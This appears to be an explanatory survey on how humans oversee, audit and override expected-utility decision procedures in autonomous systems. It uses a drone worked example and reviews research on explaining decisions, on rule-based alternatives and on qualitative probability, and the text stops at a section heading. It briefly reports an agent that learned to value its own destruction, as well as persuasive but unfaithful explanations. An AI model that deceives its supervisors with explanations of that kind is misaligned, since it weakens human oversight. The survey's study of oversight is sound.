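# Human oversight and auditing of expected-utility decision procedures in autonomous systems

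## What does an expected-utility procedure compute, and what is there to supervise?

Expected utility is a way of scoring actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an action gets a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is considered to be. The action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. A machine follows an expected-utility procedure if it scores its available actions this way and takes the one with the highest score. The idea began with gamblers and grew into a general theory of rational choice. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, recounts that researchers were building it into programs for medical diagnosis by the 1960s.

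A diagnostic program can leave the final decision to a doctor, but when a system acts on its own scores, no person has the final decision unless someone has given a supervisor the authority to check, stop or change what the system does. Whether the supervisor can do this job depends first on what the procedure computes and how much of the computation they can see.

### The formula and its four parts

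The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) · u(a,s)

Here s is a state of the world, something outside the machine's control that affects the result. P(s|a) is the probability of state s given action a, and u(a,s) is the utility of the outcome of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over all the states.

For example, a drone is inspecting a power line, and there is a 0.10 chance that one of its motors is faulty. The drone can continue the inspection or return to base. Continuing is worth 100 if the motors are sound and −500 if one is faulty. Returning is worth 30 either way.

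| | No fault (0.90) | Motor fault (0.10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Return | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Continuing has an expected utility of 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = 40. This is higher than the 30 for turning back, so the drone continues. Someone who thinks it should have turned back can dispute the list of options, the probabilities, the utilities, or the rule of choosing the maximum.

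The calculation can compare only the two options in the table, although a real drone could perhaps hover and test its motors, or land in the nearest field. Thoma's *Decision Theory* distinguishes "grand world" problems from coarser, small-world ones. A grand world problem, a term from the statistician Leonard Savage, specifies every eventuality that might matter to the choice. Nobody solves problems that large. People solve small-world versions instead, and the philosopher James Joyce holds that this is rational to the extent that they have good reason to expect the same answer from the full problem. Henrion and colleagues give modellers similar advice. Since almost anything might be relevant, they suggest adding a detail if it is likely to change the recommended decision.

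The 0.10 could come from a count of failures over thousands of flights or from one engineer's hunch about a motor that has hardly flown. Both are legitimate sources if a probability expresses a degree of belief, as Henrion and colleagues understand it, but the formula does not record which one was used. Thoma illustrates the problem with two coins. Someone has flipped the first thousands of times and concluded that it is fair, while the second has been flipped only twice, landing heads once and tails once. Many people assign both coins a 0.5 probability of heads and still prefer to bet on the first. Standard expected utility theory cannot account for that preference, though a supervisor might well share it.

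The "given a" in P(s|a) also needs checking. Suppose past operators mostly recalled drones whose motors already sounded rough. Faults would then be more common in the flight records of drones that returned, even though flying home does not cause faults. Philosophers disagree about whether such a correlation should count in choosing an action. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theory counts only what the action helps to bring about. Even an examiner who takes no side has to find out which kind of probability the engineers used.

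Utilities are harder to check than they look, because the ranking of outcomes does not determine the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, at 4.4 against 4. A supervisor who agrees that a crash is the worst outcome in the drone's table therefore still has to judge whether −500 is the right utility for it.

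One defence of choosing the option with the highest expected utility appeals to the long run. Over many independent flights with these odds, the average result will very probably be close to 40 per flight if the drones continue, and to 30 if they return. But a single flight that continues scores either 100 or −500, and some decisions come up only once. The defence also assumes that faults are independent, which they would not be if the whole fleet had motors from the same bad batch. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, lists four standing challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A supervisor who would accept an average ten points lower to avoid a one-in-ten chance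 of a crash is raising the last challenge, unless the −500 already covers everything bad about crashing.

### Where the utilities come from

The usual justification for assigning numbers to outcomes is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which yield various outcomes with given chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions on these preferences. First, the chooser can compare any two lotteries. Second, the preferences never run in a circle. Third, if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Fourth, if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the chooser always prefers the lottery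 with the higher expected utility.

The third condition also provides a way to measure preferences. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top.

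The bottom and top of the scale are arbitrary, though. If we divide every utility in the drone's table by 10 and add 50, the 100 becomes 60, the 30 becomes 53 and the −500 becomes 0. Continuing now scores 54 and returning 53, which looks like a near tie where before it looked like a clear win, but the decision problem and the preferences are the same. Only ratios between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes, so a reader can't interpret a ten-point gap without knowing what one point represents.

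People also readily break the fourth condition. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, one ticket drawn from 100 determines the prize. Many people choose a certain $2,400 over a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. No utility function over the sums of money fits both choices. Philosophers still argue about whether such people are making a mistake, but an operator with these preferences cannot give them to a machine as a utility function without changing them.

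Preferences can be consistent and still be unacceptable. An operator who rates a crash into a school playground at −5 can satisfy all of the theorem's four conditions. The theorem also provides no common scale for different people's utilities, so it can't determine how much the wishes of the people under the power line should count against the operator's.

### A standard, a description or a calculation

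"The drone maximises expected utility" can mean several things, which Thoma distinguishes by what the theory is used for. As a standard, the theory lets an onlooker judge a choice by working out which action had the highest expected utility, regardless of how the chooser decided. A drone with a single fixed rule, never to turn back before the last pylon, would meet this standard on this flight. As a description, the theory lets an observer look for probabilities and utilities that would make sense of a series of choices. As a method, it is a procedure the chooser itself follows, calculating expected utilities and acting on the result.

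It is easy to read too much into a description of a system as an expected-utility maximiser, because the description can fit a system that doesn't have the utilities it assigns. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explanatory web article, imagines a hospital administrator who approves every purchase that saves a life for less than $500,000 and refuses every one that costs more than $600,000 per life, with no options in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have let himself think of a price at all.

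*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility trivially fits any behaviour if an observer may assign utilities to whole histories of action. The observer can assign 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other. A supervisor learns nothing about the next flight from such a fit.

When a system explicitly calculates expected utility, an examiner can inspect the numbers it stores. But the system may not compute the maximum exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can do so in a feasible time, so the agent has to approximate. The approximation method is then part of the procedure, and the examiner has to check it along with the stored numbers.

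A flight involves many decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. If a motor ran hot an hour ago and the state doesn't record it, the model doesn't take it into account.

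A policy assigns an action to every state. The action value Q(s,a) is an expected utility, namely the expected total of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. If the drone worked this way, its value of 40 for continuing would include the rewards from its actions at all the remaining pylons. In the drone's table, "state" means what the drone does not know, but in an MDP the system observes its state, and the uncertainty about the motor goes into the transition probabilities.

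### What the supervisor can read, and what the supervisor can do

If engineers know an MDP's probabilities and rewards, and the problem is small enough to tabulate, they can compute the best policy directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that engineers typically do not know these values, so the system has to learn a policy. A supervisor inspecting the system will find something very different in the two cases.

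In a written-out model, such as the drone's table, people have specified the options, probabilities and utilities, and anyone with access can read them. According to Henrion and colleagues, analysts build such models by breaking the hard judgement about which decision is best into simpler ones about the chances of particular events and preferences among particular outcomes, then combining these by calculation. A learned objective is whatever a trained system in effect pursues. Nobody wrote its utilities down, so there may be no figure like the drone table's −500 to find. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that even the engineers who design current AI systems often cannot follow how these systems reason, except by reading the text the systems produce as they work.

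Levine's drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the destination. If the model were written out, a reader could trace the accident to the map. Someone who saw only the behaviour could explain it about equally well by a false belief or a bad goal. Designs can also be mixed, for example with a trained network supplying the 0.10 probability and engineers supplying the utilities. Even when the numbers are legible, they can be the wrong ones to use. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users, but whose makers measure success by time spent on the platform. Anyone can read that measure, but content that leaves people angry can still score well on it.

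Supervision involves three tasks. The first is understanding a decision, which means knowing why the drone continued when it could have returned. The second is auditing, in which someone other than the operator or builder examines the procedure or its decisions against a stated standard. The third is overriding, in which a human stops the system or replaces its chosen action.

A system can be open to one of these without being open to the others. An operator can fully understand the sum from 0.10 to 40 and have no radio link to the drone. Another may have a working recall button but, because she doesn't know what the scores mean, be unable to tell which flights to recall. If the numbers are right, each needless recall loses ten points on average. An auditor might establish months later that the true fault rate was double the one in the model, which the operator who followed the sum had no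 reason to suspect, but this would come too late for the flights already made. None of these three abilities makes anyone answerable for a crash. Levine draws a related distinction for AI systems generally between legibility, which concerns internal structure, and steerability, which concerns whether simple interventions change behaviour predictably. He expects progress on legibility to help with steerability, which is a reason to pursue both, but they are still separate properties.

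How much each task matters depends on the person's role in the process. With a human in the loop, a person must take part before a decision takes effect, so the drone shows its values of 40 and 30 and waits for confirmation. That person needs to understand the choice in the time allowed, or the confirmation is a formality. With a human on the loop, the drone continues by itself while someone watches and can recall it. The watcher needs to notice trouble early and have a recall command that works. With a human out of the loop, the drone acts and nobody can step in. This is the case once it flies beyond radio range, when people can only audit it before take-off or after landing. Deferral differs from all three because the system itself chooses to wait for a human decision.

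## Can a supervisor be told why the procedure chose as it did?

The drone continued its inspection because continuing scored 40 and returning scored 30. This answer is complete but not much use to an operator deciding whether to recall the drone, because she needs to know why continuing scored higher.

When there are only two options, the supervisor can find out why the procedure chose one by subtracting their utilities. If the motors are sound, continuing is worth 70 more than returning, and if one is faulty, continuing is worth 530 less. Multiplying each difference by its probability gives a weighted gain of 0.90 × 70 = 63 and a weighted loss of 0.10 × 530 = 53, so the procedure chooses to continue. The gain is nearly a fifth larger than the loss whichever scale the engineers use for the utilities.

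Many decision models are too big for this. They can contain thousands of outcomes or a long series of later decisions, so someone has to pick out the part of the calculation that determined the choice. Researchers have been writing programs to do this automatically since the 1980s.

### From a decision tree to a sentence

*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988), some of the earliest work on such explanations, describes a program meant to give physicians the results of decision analysis without mathematical arguments. The program works on a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice and every chance event, and compares two of the choices. It first finds what makes their expected utilities differ. This may be an asymmetry in the tree, such as a complication that can follow only one of two treatments,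 or a quantity that is larger on one branch than at the matching place on the other. The program then selects an explanation technique, applies it to the most significant variables and builds a symbolic expression that justifies the choice. Finally, it turns the expression into English, with no formulas, probabilities or utilities.

For the drone, such a text might read: "Continuing is better. The motors are probably sound, and if they are, finishing the inspection is worth more than returning early. A faulty motor would make continuing much worse, but a fault is unlikely."

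All of that is true, but nobody could learn from it that the margin is only 10, or that the unlikely loss cancels most of the likely gain. If the chance of a fault were 0.01, the gain would be 69.3, the loss 5.3 and the margin 64, and the same sentences would still be true. An operator who slightly doubts the motor should be much readier to recall the drone when the margin is 10 than when it is 64, but she can't tell from these sentences which margin she has.

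The word "unlikely" is also ambiguous. Henrion and Druzdzel reviewed experiments on such phrases around 1990 in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*. People mostly agree on how to rank the phrases, but they attach different numbers to them, and the numbers change with context. "Unlikely" may mean one probability for an allergy to an antibiotic and another for death during an operation. Their program can print the phrase and the number together, as in "unlikely (p=0.1)". The drone's text could do the same and also state that the gain and the loss come to 63 and 53, which would add perhaps ten words.

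### Trade-offs and likely stories

Each utility in the drone's table is a single number that may combine several objectives, such as safety, cost and delay. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987), a doctoral thesis proposal, describes a planned program that would explain choices among options that do well on some objectives and badly on others. In one example, a computer operator's print queue is nearly full because a huge file is waiting for a disabled printer. The operator can delete the file, print it on expensive paper, copy it to tape or send it back to its owner. Each option wastes something or annoys someone. An additive model scores every option on every objective, multiplies each score by the objective's weight and adds the results. The arithmetic is the same as for expected utility, with weights in place of probabilities, so an explanation can again show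 what favours an option and what counts against it.

Klein also wanted users to be able to change the model when its justification failed to convince them. The original numbers might have been wrong, the experts might have changed their minds, or a new option might have turned up. Edward Shortliffe, who co-wrote the medical program, sat on Klein's thesis committee, and the two later published *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1994).

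A supervisor may accept the weights and still want to know how the evidence led to a probability. To find out how people reason from evidence to probabilities, Henrion and Druzdzel recorded volunteers thinking aloud. In one problem, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, which could mean a cold or an allergy to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture and then hears a dog bark. The volunteers hardly used numbers and reasoned in two distinct ways, each of which became a method of explanation.

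Qualitative propagation follows the direction of each influence through a network of causes and effects. Suppose someone who is sneezing finds paw prints and hears barking. The barking makes a dog more likely. A dog would explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely, and so does an allergy. A cold is then a more likely cause of the sneezing. As Henrion and Druzdzel admit, this gives little idea of how large any effect is. The explanation "The motor is running hot, which makes a fault more likely, which counts against continuing" is correct whether the reading raises the drone's fault probability from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.05 to 0.30, but the drone should turn back only in the second case.

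The scenario method compares a few complete stories that fit the evidence. If the only evidence is that Harry sneezed, the story with a cold and no cat has a probability of 0.47, and the story with a cat allergy and no cold has 0.48. Other stories that include a cold add about 0.06, so a cold is slightly more likely than not. The first two stories account for nearly all of the probability, and most people can keep both in mind.

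The program can leave out an improbable outcome that matters to the decision. It groups the less probable stories together when their combined share is under 15%. If a designer applied the same cut-off to the outcomes of continuing the drone's flight, the crash, at 0.10, would be grouped with the remainder, even though it accounts for all of the 53. Henrion and Druzdzel recognized this problem and suggested that, for decisions, the program should rank stories by their effect on expected utility. An unlikely death can belong higher in the explanation than a likelier story in which little is at stake.

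### Explaining one step of a longer plan

The value of an action in a Markov decision process is harder to explain because it includes everything the system expects to follow from the action. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) starts by rewriting this value as a sum. Each term is the reward for a kind of situation multiplied by the number of times the system expects to reach it. A template turns the term into a sentence. For example, the paper's course-advising system for computer science students produces the explanation that a recommended pair of courses leads to completing all the required electives by the final academic term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action".

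One such sentence proves little, because a poor action may also be likely to lead somewhere good. Khan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of terms that proves the action is best. Their program assumes the lowest possible reward for everything it leaves out, and adds terms until

(sum of the included terms) + (worst case for the rest) > (value of the best alternative)

If the action still ranks first under that assumption, the omitted terms cannot change the result. In the course adviser, one or two terms were enough in all 182 states tested. In a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, where the explanations are for caregivers, six of a possible 19 terms were always enough. Explanations generally needed more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good.

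In the drone example, the completed inspection contributes 0.90 × 100 = 90. If the explanation leaves out the other outcome, the method assumes the worst reward, −500, for the remaining 0.10, which is also the actual reward for a crash. The total is 90 − 50 = 40, which still beats 30, so the explanation needs only one term, that continuing leads to a completed inspection about 0.9 times. This proves to an engineer that the software maximised correctly, but it doesn't tell a supervisor who is deciding whether to recall the drone that it could crash.

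Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the value by type of reward. The system learns a separate action value for each type c, and these add up to the whole:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

To compare two actions, the method subtracts their values type by type and draws the differences as bars. Suppose the drone's engineers record the 100 as inspection value, the −500 as crash damage and the 30 as the benefit of returning early. Compared with returning, continuing then has +90 for inspection, −50 for crash damage and −30 for the early return it gives up. These sum to 10, the same total advantage for continuing as before.

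When there are many bars, a shortened version keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, along with just enough disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is needed. For the drone, it keeps the 90, which outweighs the total disadvantage of 80 by itself, and the 50. This version shows the crash again, but a reader will probably take the margin to be 40 when it is actually 10. With only three bars, it is better to show them all.

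The bars are useful only if they describe what the system will really do. In an earlier learning method, hybrid reward architecture, each component learns as if all later actions would serve that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a grid world containing gold and treasure. From the square below the treasure, the agent kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. The gold component predicted that the agent could still fetch the gold, the treasure component predicted that it could still fetch the treasure, and the sum counted both. Their preferred method instead updates every component using the action with the highest total. They proved that, when the values fit in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy.

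Accurate components can also reveal a badly designed objective. In a simulated moon landing, the researchers found that shaping rewards, extra rewards that engineers add to guide learning, determined almost all of the agent's decisions. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choice depended on bonuses for low speed and closeness to the pad, which a single score per action would not have shown.

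Reading such displays takes some effort for people without training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a study in which 124 participants with no background in AI watched an agent choose targets at 14 points in a strategy game. Some saw reward bars, some saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that most affected the agent's values, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither, although people who saw bars did better overall than people who did not. One participant reached a conclusion that a supervisor would want to know about, that the agent had come to put a positive value on its own destruction because staying alive would force it to attack its allies.

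Even separate bars do not show when each reward is expected. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, note that action values compress a whole future into one number, and they explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected after it. An earlier method, from *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), estimates when a reward will arrive, how large it will be and how confident the agent is of receiving it. The drone's operator can let it carry on and decide later if most of its crash risk lies beyond the tenth pylon, but she has to decide at once if the risk lies at the next one.

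### Comparing the choice with an alternative

The students who tried the course adviser kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by comparing the chosen action with a particular alternative.

The user can supply the alternative. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a user asking an agent why it went up and then right instead of right until it met a wall and then up. Their method raises the learned values of the actions the user suggested, which produces a second policy. It then simulates both policies and lists the consequences that only one of them has, in terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". The simulation may rely on a learned model of the environment,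 and if that model is wrong, the comparison will be wrong too. In a pilot survey of 82 people, respondents tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action. The survey measured what people preferred, which may differ from what would help them supervise.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that finds the alternatives itself. In its example, a robot drives through a building and minimizes a single weighted score that combines travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the planner looks for a route that does better on it and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route improves on one objective without doing worse on another. The software then uses a template to explain the tradeoff. For instance, the explanation might say that the other route would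 get the robot there five minutes sooner but with 0.4 more expected collisions, and that under the robot's weights the time saved does not justify the collisions. The paper recommends choosing alternatives that differ noticeably from the plan, since people learn little from comparing two nearly identical routes.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether this helps people judge a plan. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven for invalid answers. Each participant received a price list that put a dollar value on each second of travel and on the other objectives, then decided whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with priorities that differed from the price list. The 49 people in the control group saw the map, the plan and its expected results. The 50 in the treatment group also saw one to three alternatives with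 the explanations. Each person judged three plans, giving 297 answers in total.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The study's regression coefficients imply that, when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, typical participants would be right about 44% of the time without explanations and about 75% with them. When the priorities matched, the figures are about 68% and 89%. Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. But participants were no less confident when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, even though they were wrong more often.

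This is good evidence that seeing the rejected options helps people notice an objective they don't share. But the participants had an easier job than most supervisors, because the experimenters gave them their preferences as a price list.

### Persuasive explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is persuasive if it gets people to accept a decision, and faithful if it correctly describes how the procedure reached it. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and some early work openly aimed at persuasion. Langlotz and colleagues suggested that explanations like theirs might be "more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians". Persuasion is a reasonable aim if the advice is good, but a supervisor is there partly to catch bad advice.

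Khan and colleagues tested their course adviser on 37 students, who each rated three of its explanations. In 26 of the 111 cases a student initially disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of those the explanation changed the student's mind. As the researchers say, this is a sign that the explanations influenced students. The study did not measure whether the nine recommendations suited those students, so it does not show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

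An explanation can also help people without being faithful to the system's reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words, which revealed nothing about the system's reasons, still raised it by about 7.

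For a written-out model, anyone can check an explanation's faithfulness with a calculator. The gain and the loss in the drone's explanation must differ by 10 because the scores differ by 10. For a learned system, someone has to test faithfulness, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did by comparing the learned components with exact values in their grid world. Neither check detects an explanation that is accurate but omits the crash or the size of the margin, so it also matters who decides what to leave out. An operator who can ask for the full list of reasons depends less on that choice than one who sees only the shortest proof.

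A faithful explanation can still mislead if the model is wrong. Suppose the true chance of a motor fault is 0.20, double the figure in the table. The expected gain from continuing is then 0.80 × 70 = 56 and the expected loss is 0.20 × 530 = 106, so the drone should go home. An explanation based on the table would compare 63 with 53, which accurately describes the model's calculation but wrongly supports continuing.

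Some explanations make a model's errors easier to find, though none can guarantee that the model is right. A mechanic can check a fault probability of 0.10 against the maintenance log more easily than she can check the statement "a fault is unlikely." The course adviser's explanations also helped the researchers learn what its model lacked. Most of the students who continued to disagree did so because of a missing factor, and participants asked for a richer model that included their interests and career plans. Klein had this use in mind when he proposed letting people repair a model whose justification did not convince them.

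### What an explanation is worth to the person deciding

Guo and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. They begin with the result that a perfect reasoner who already has a system's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because processing information cannot add to it. Explanations are useful because people are not perfect reasoners. An operator with thirty seconds to decide may have the whole table in front of her and still not see that the fault probability is what matters.

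Before testing an explanation on people, the researchers calculate the most it could improve results. They take the best result anyone could achieve using all the information about each case and subtract the best result from treating every case alike. For the drone, the best way to treat every flight alike is to always continue, which scores 40 on average. An operator who could recognise every faulty motor in time would continue on the sound flights and return on the others, for an average of 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 30 = 93. The difference, 53, is the most that information about the motor could add. It equals the expected loss in the original comparison because this operator would avoid exactly that loss.

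How much of the 53 the operator can gain depends on what she knows. If she has no information about this particular motor and the table is right, no explanation can help her do better than letting the drone continue. If she can hear a rattle that the model doesn't take into account, an explanation that points her to the fault probability could help a lot. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that, for AI advice in general, a plain statement that a system is unreliable may help more than a detailed explanation of its output, if it prompts people to use what only they know.

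They also subtract what people's own decisions already capture, then measure the actual effect by giving explanations to only some people. In a second experiment they reanalysed, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The calculation would have predicted this, since the explanations contained almost nothing that the participants' own judgements had missed. Results like these are common. A meta-analysis the researchers cite, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies, found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

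In these examples everyone agrees on what counts as a good result. But an operator may disagree with the utilities and want to know whether the drone's choice is best by her own standards. Sukkerd and colleagues set this task, and explanations helped considerably. Suppose the operator would put a crash at −650 where the table has −500. The expected loss from continuing becomes 0.10 × 680 = 68, which is more than the gain of 63, so she should recall the drone. She can work this out if the explanation includes the numbers. If she is told only that a fault is unlikely, she may well agree and let the drone fly on.

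## Are rules and arguments easier to supervise than numbers?

An operator can compare her own utility for a crash with the drone's −500 only if she can put a number on a crash. Many people would rather give reasons, such as that the motor sounds rough or the inspection is nearly done. A machine can also work with reasons, by applying rules such as "if a motor runs hot, suspect a fault" or by collecting arguments for and against each option. A supervisor can then read its decision in words she might have used herself.

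Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, argued for building machines that decide using rules and arguments. They worked on medical decision support at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London but were already thinking about machines that would act without a doctor.

### The case against numbers

Their first complaint is that expected utility covers only a small part of a decision. Before anyone can weigh the options, someone has to notice that a decision is needed, find out what the options are and gather information.

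Fox and Krause also find the numbers obscure. A subjective probability reflects the bets a person would accept, and the theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but it explains little about what they represent or how people arrive at them. Utilities are similarly obscure, because a single number for a medical treatment has to combine its cost, painfulness and chance of success, which people don't normally measure on one scale. If there is little data behind the numbers, fine differences between them give an illusion of precision.

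The last complaint concerns supervision. A decision aid can rely on its user to ignore absurd advice and notice when the program has misunderstood the problem. An autonomous system can't count on such a user, so Fox and Krause want it to keep an explicit record of its goals, what it believes and why. They mention HOMER, a simulated submarine that sets off to collect a package from a pier and finds a large ship in its way. HOMER has to recognise how the ship affects its plan and make a new one, and a table of options drawn up before departure would be little help with that.

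Not all of these complaints are objections to using numbers. A system could use rules to find its options and expected utility to choose among them, and engineers could store the reasons for each probability alongside it. The complaint about meaning is harder to answer, because a supervisor can't check the −500 unless someone can tell her what it stands for.

### Arguments with signs and grounds

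Fox and Krause propose a "symbolic decision procedure", which represents the knowledge needed to define, organise and make a decision. It uses arguments, each made up of a proposition, a sign and grounds. The sign gives the argument's force, which in the simplest version is "confirmed", "supported", "opposed" or "eliminated". The grounds are the facts behind the argument and the theories that connect them to the proposition. For instance, a patient's age and weight loss may support the proposition that the patient has cancer.

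The program then uses the signs to put each proposition into one or more of four classes:

- *Conceivable*: no argument eliminates it.
- *Possible*: it is conceivable, and at least one argument supports it.
- *Plausible*: it is possible, and no argument opposes it.
- *Confirmed*: it is conceivable, and at least one argument confirms it.

A supervisor can trace a class back to its arguments and each argument back to its facts. If a doctor learns that a patient's medication could have caused an abnormal test result, she can see which arguments relied on that result, which she could not do from a probability alone.

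The drone's decision might look like this:

| Option | Argument for | Argument against | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | It would finish the inspection | A motor may be faulty, and the drone would crash | Possible |
| Return | It would avoid the risk of a crash | It would leave the inspection unfinished | Possible |

Both options are possible and neither is plausible, so the scheme gives no basis for choosing between them. Counting arguments doesn't help either, since each option has one for and one against. The table would be the same whether the chance of a fault were 0.01 or 0.50. Fox and Krause admit that the four classes are coarse, though they found them adequate for the Oxford System of Medicine, a program that assisted general practitioners. A doctor can use her own judgment to choose from a shortlist of possible diagnoses, but the drone has to act even when the scheme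 leaves two options tied.

Suppose the engineers break the tie by adding a rule that avoiding a crash takes priority over finishing an inspection. The drone now returns, but it would never inspect anything, because any motor may be faulty. So they add a threshold, and the drone returns only if the chance of a fault is above 0.05. This rule is easy to state and to check against a flight log. If the other utilities stay as they are, a threshold of 0.05 is right for someone who rates a crash at −1,300, since 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,300) = 30, the same as the utility of returning. Anyone who defends the rule therefore has to defend a judgement about how bad a crash is, but the rule, unlike the original table, doesn't show that judgement. The rule's practical advantage is that people who disagree about the utilities can still agree on a limit.

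*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) describes another way to settle a conflict without numbers. If there is a reason to prefer A and a reason to prefer B, a third reason may cast doubt on the first, which leaves B ahead. Suppose the only ground for suspecting the drone's motor was a rough noise, and the log shows that a mechanic replaced that motor this morning. The argument against continuing then fails, and continuing becomes plausible. This method handles new information well, but it can't help when both reasons still hold. By 2013 Fox accepted expected utility as one way of combining reasons.

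### What the tests compared

The evidence in Fox and Krause's paper comes mainly from medical diagnosis. Fox and other colleagues had compared a simple Bayesian program with a set of rules, using the records of some 400 patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. The Bayesian program calculated the probability of each condition from the symptoms, while the rules contained no probabilities. Both were right about 70% of the time, but the rules needed only half the symptom data.

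The program that achieved this impressive result did not use the four classes. It counted the arguments for and against each diagnosis and picked the one with the best ratio, which amounts to giving every argument the same weight. The test therefore suggests that a diagnostic program can work with very rough weights, but it provides little evidence about whether a system can choose well with no weights at all.

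Fox and Krause also cite a simulation from Chard (1991), *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*. It applied Bayes' theorem to a case of pelvic infection, once with exact probabilities and once with categories such as "likely" and "unlikely". Fox and Krause call the second version purely symbolic, although it also used Bayes' theorem, and say it differed from the first only on uncommon diagnoses. Chard reports that two or three categories did virtually as well as exact figures for conditions with a prior probability of at least 0.2, but that conditions at 0.03 or below were "completely ignored".

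For a supervisor, this is a serious failure. Suppose the drone is above a crowded street and a crash has a utility of −10,000. Even with a fault probability of 0.01, the expected loss from continuing is 0.01 × 10,030 = 100.3, more than the expected gain of 69.3, so the drone should turn back. If its software ignored rare faults, it would fly on.

*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 1994) later found nearly the opposite pattern. It tested a method that sorts probabilities into levels, each covering a factor of ten in the main tests. The task, repeated over 116 test cases, was to diagnose why a car would not start. The levels did as well as exact numbers when the average prior probability of a fault was about 0.03 or less, but much worse when it was 0.09 or 0.21. In the drone example, the fault probability of 0.10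 falls into the same top level as the 0.90 chance that the motors are sound, so the method can't rank one above the other.

Rough categories can evidently work, but someone needs an approximate idea of the probabilities to know which categories are safe. Henrion, Provan and colleagues derived their levels from a full numerical model, so their test doesn't show that experts could have supplied the levels directly. All three comparisons measured diagnostic performance, not whether a person reading the rules or categories would catch more of the machine's mistakes.

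### The reply from decision analysis

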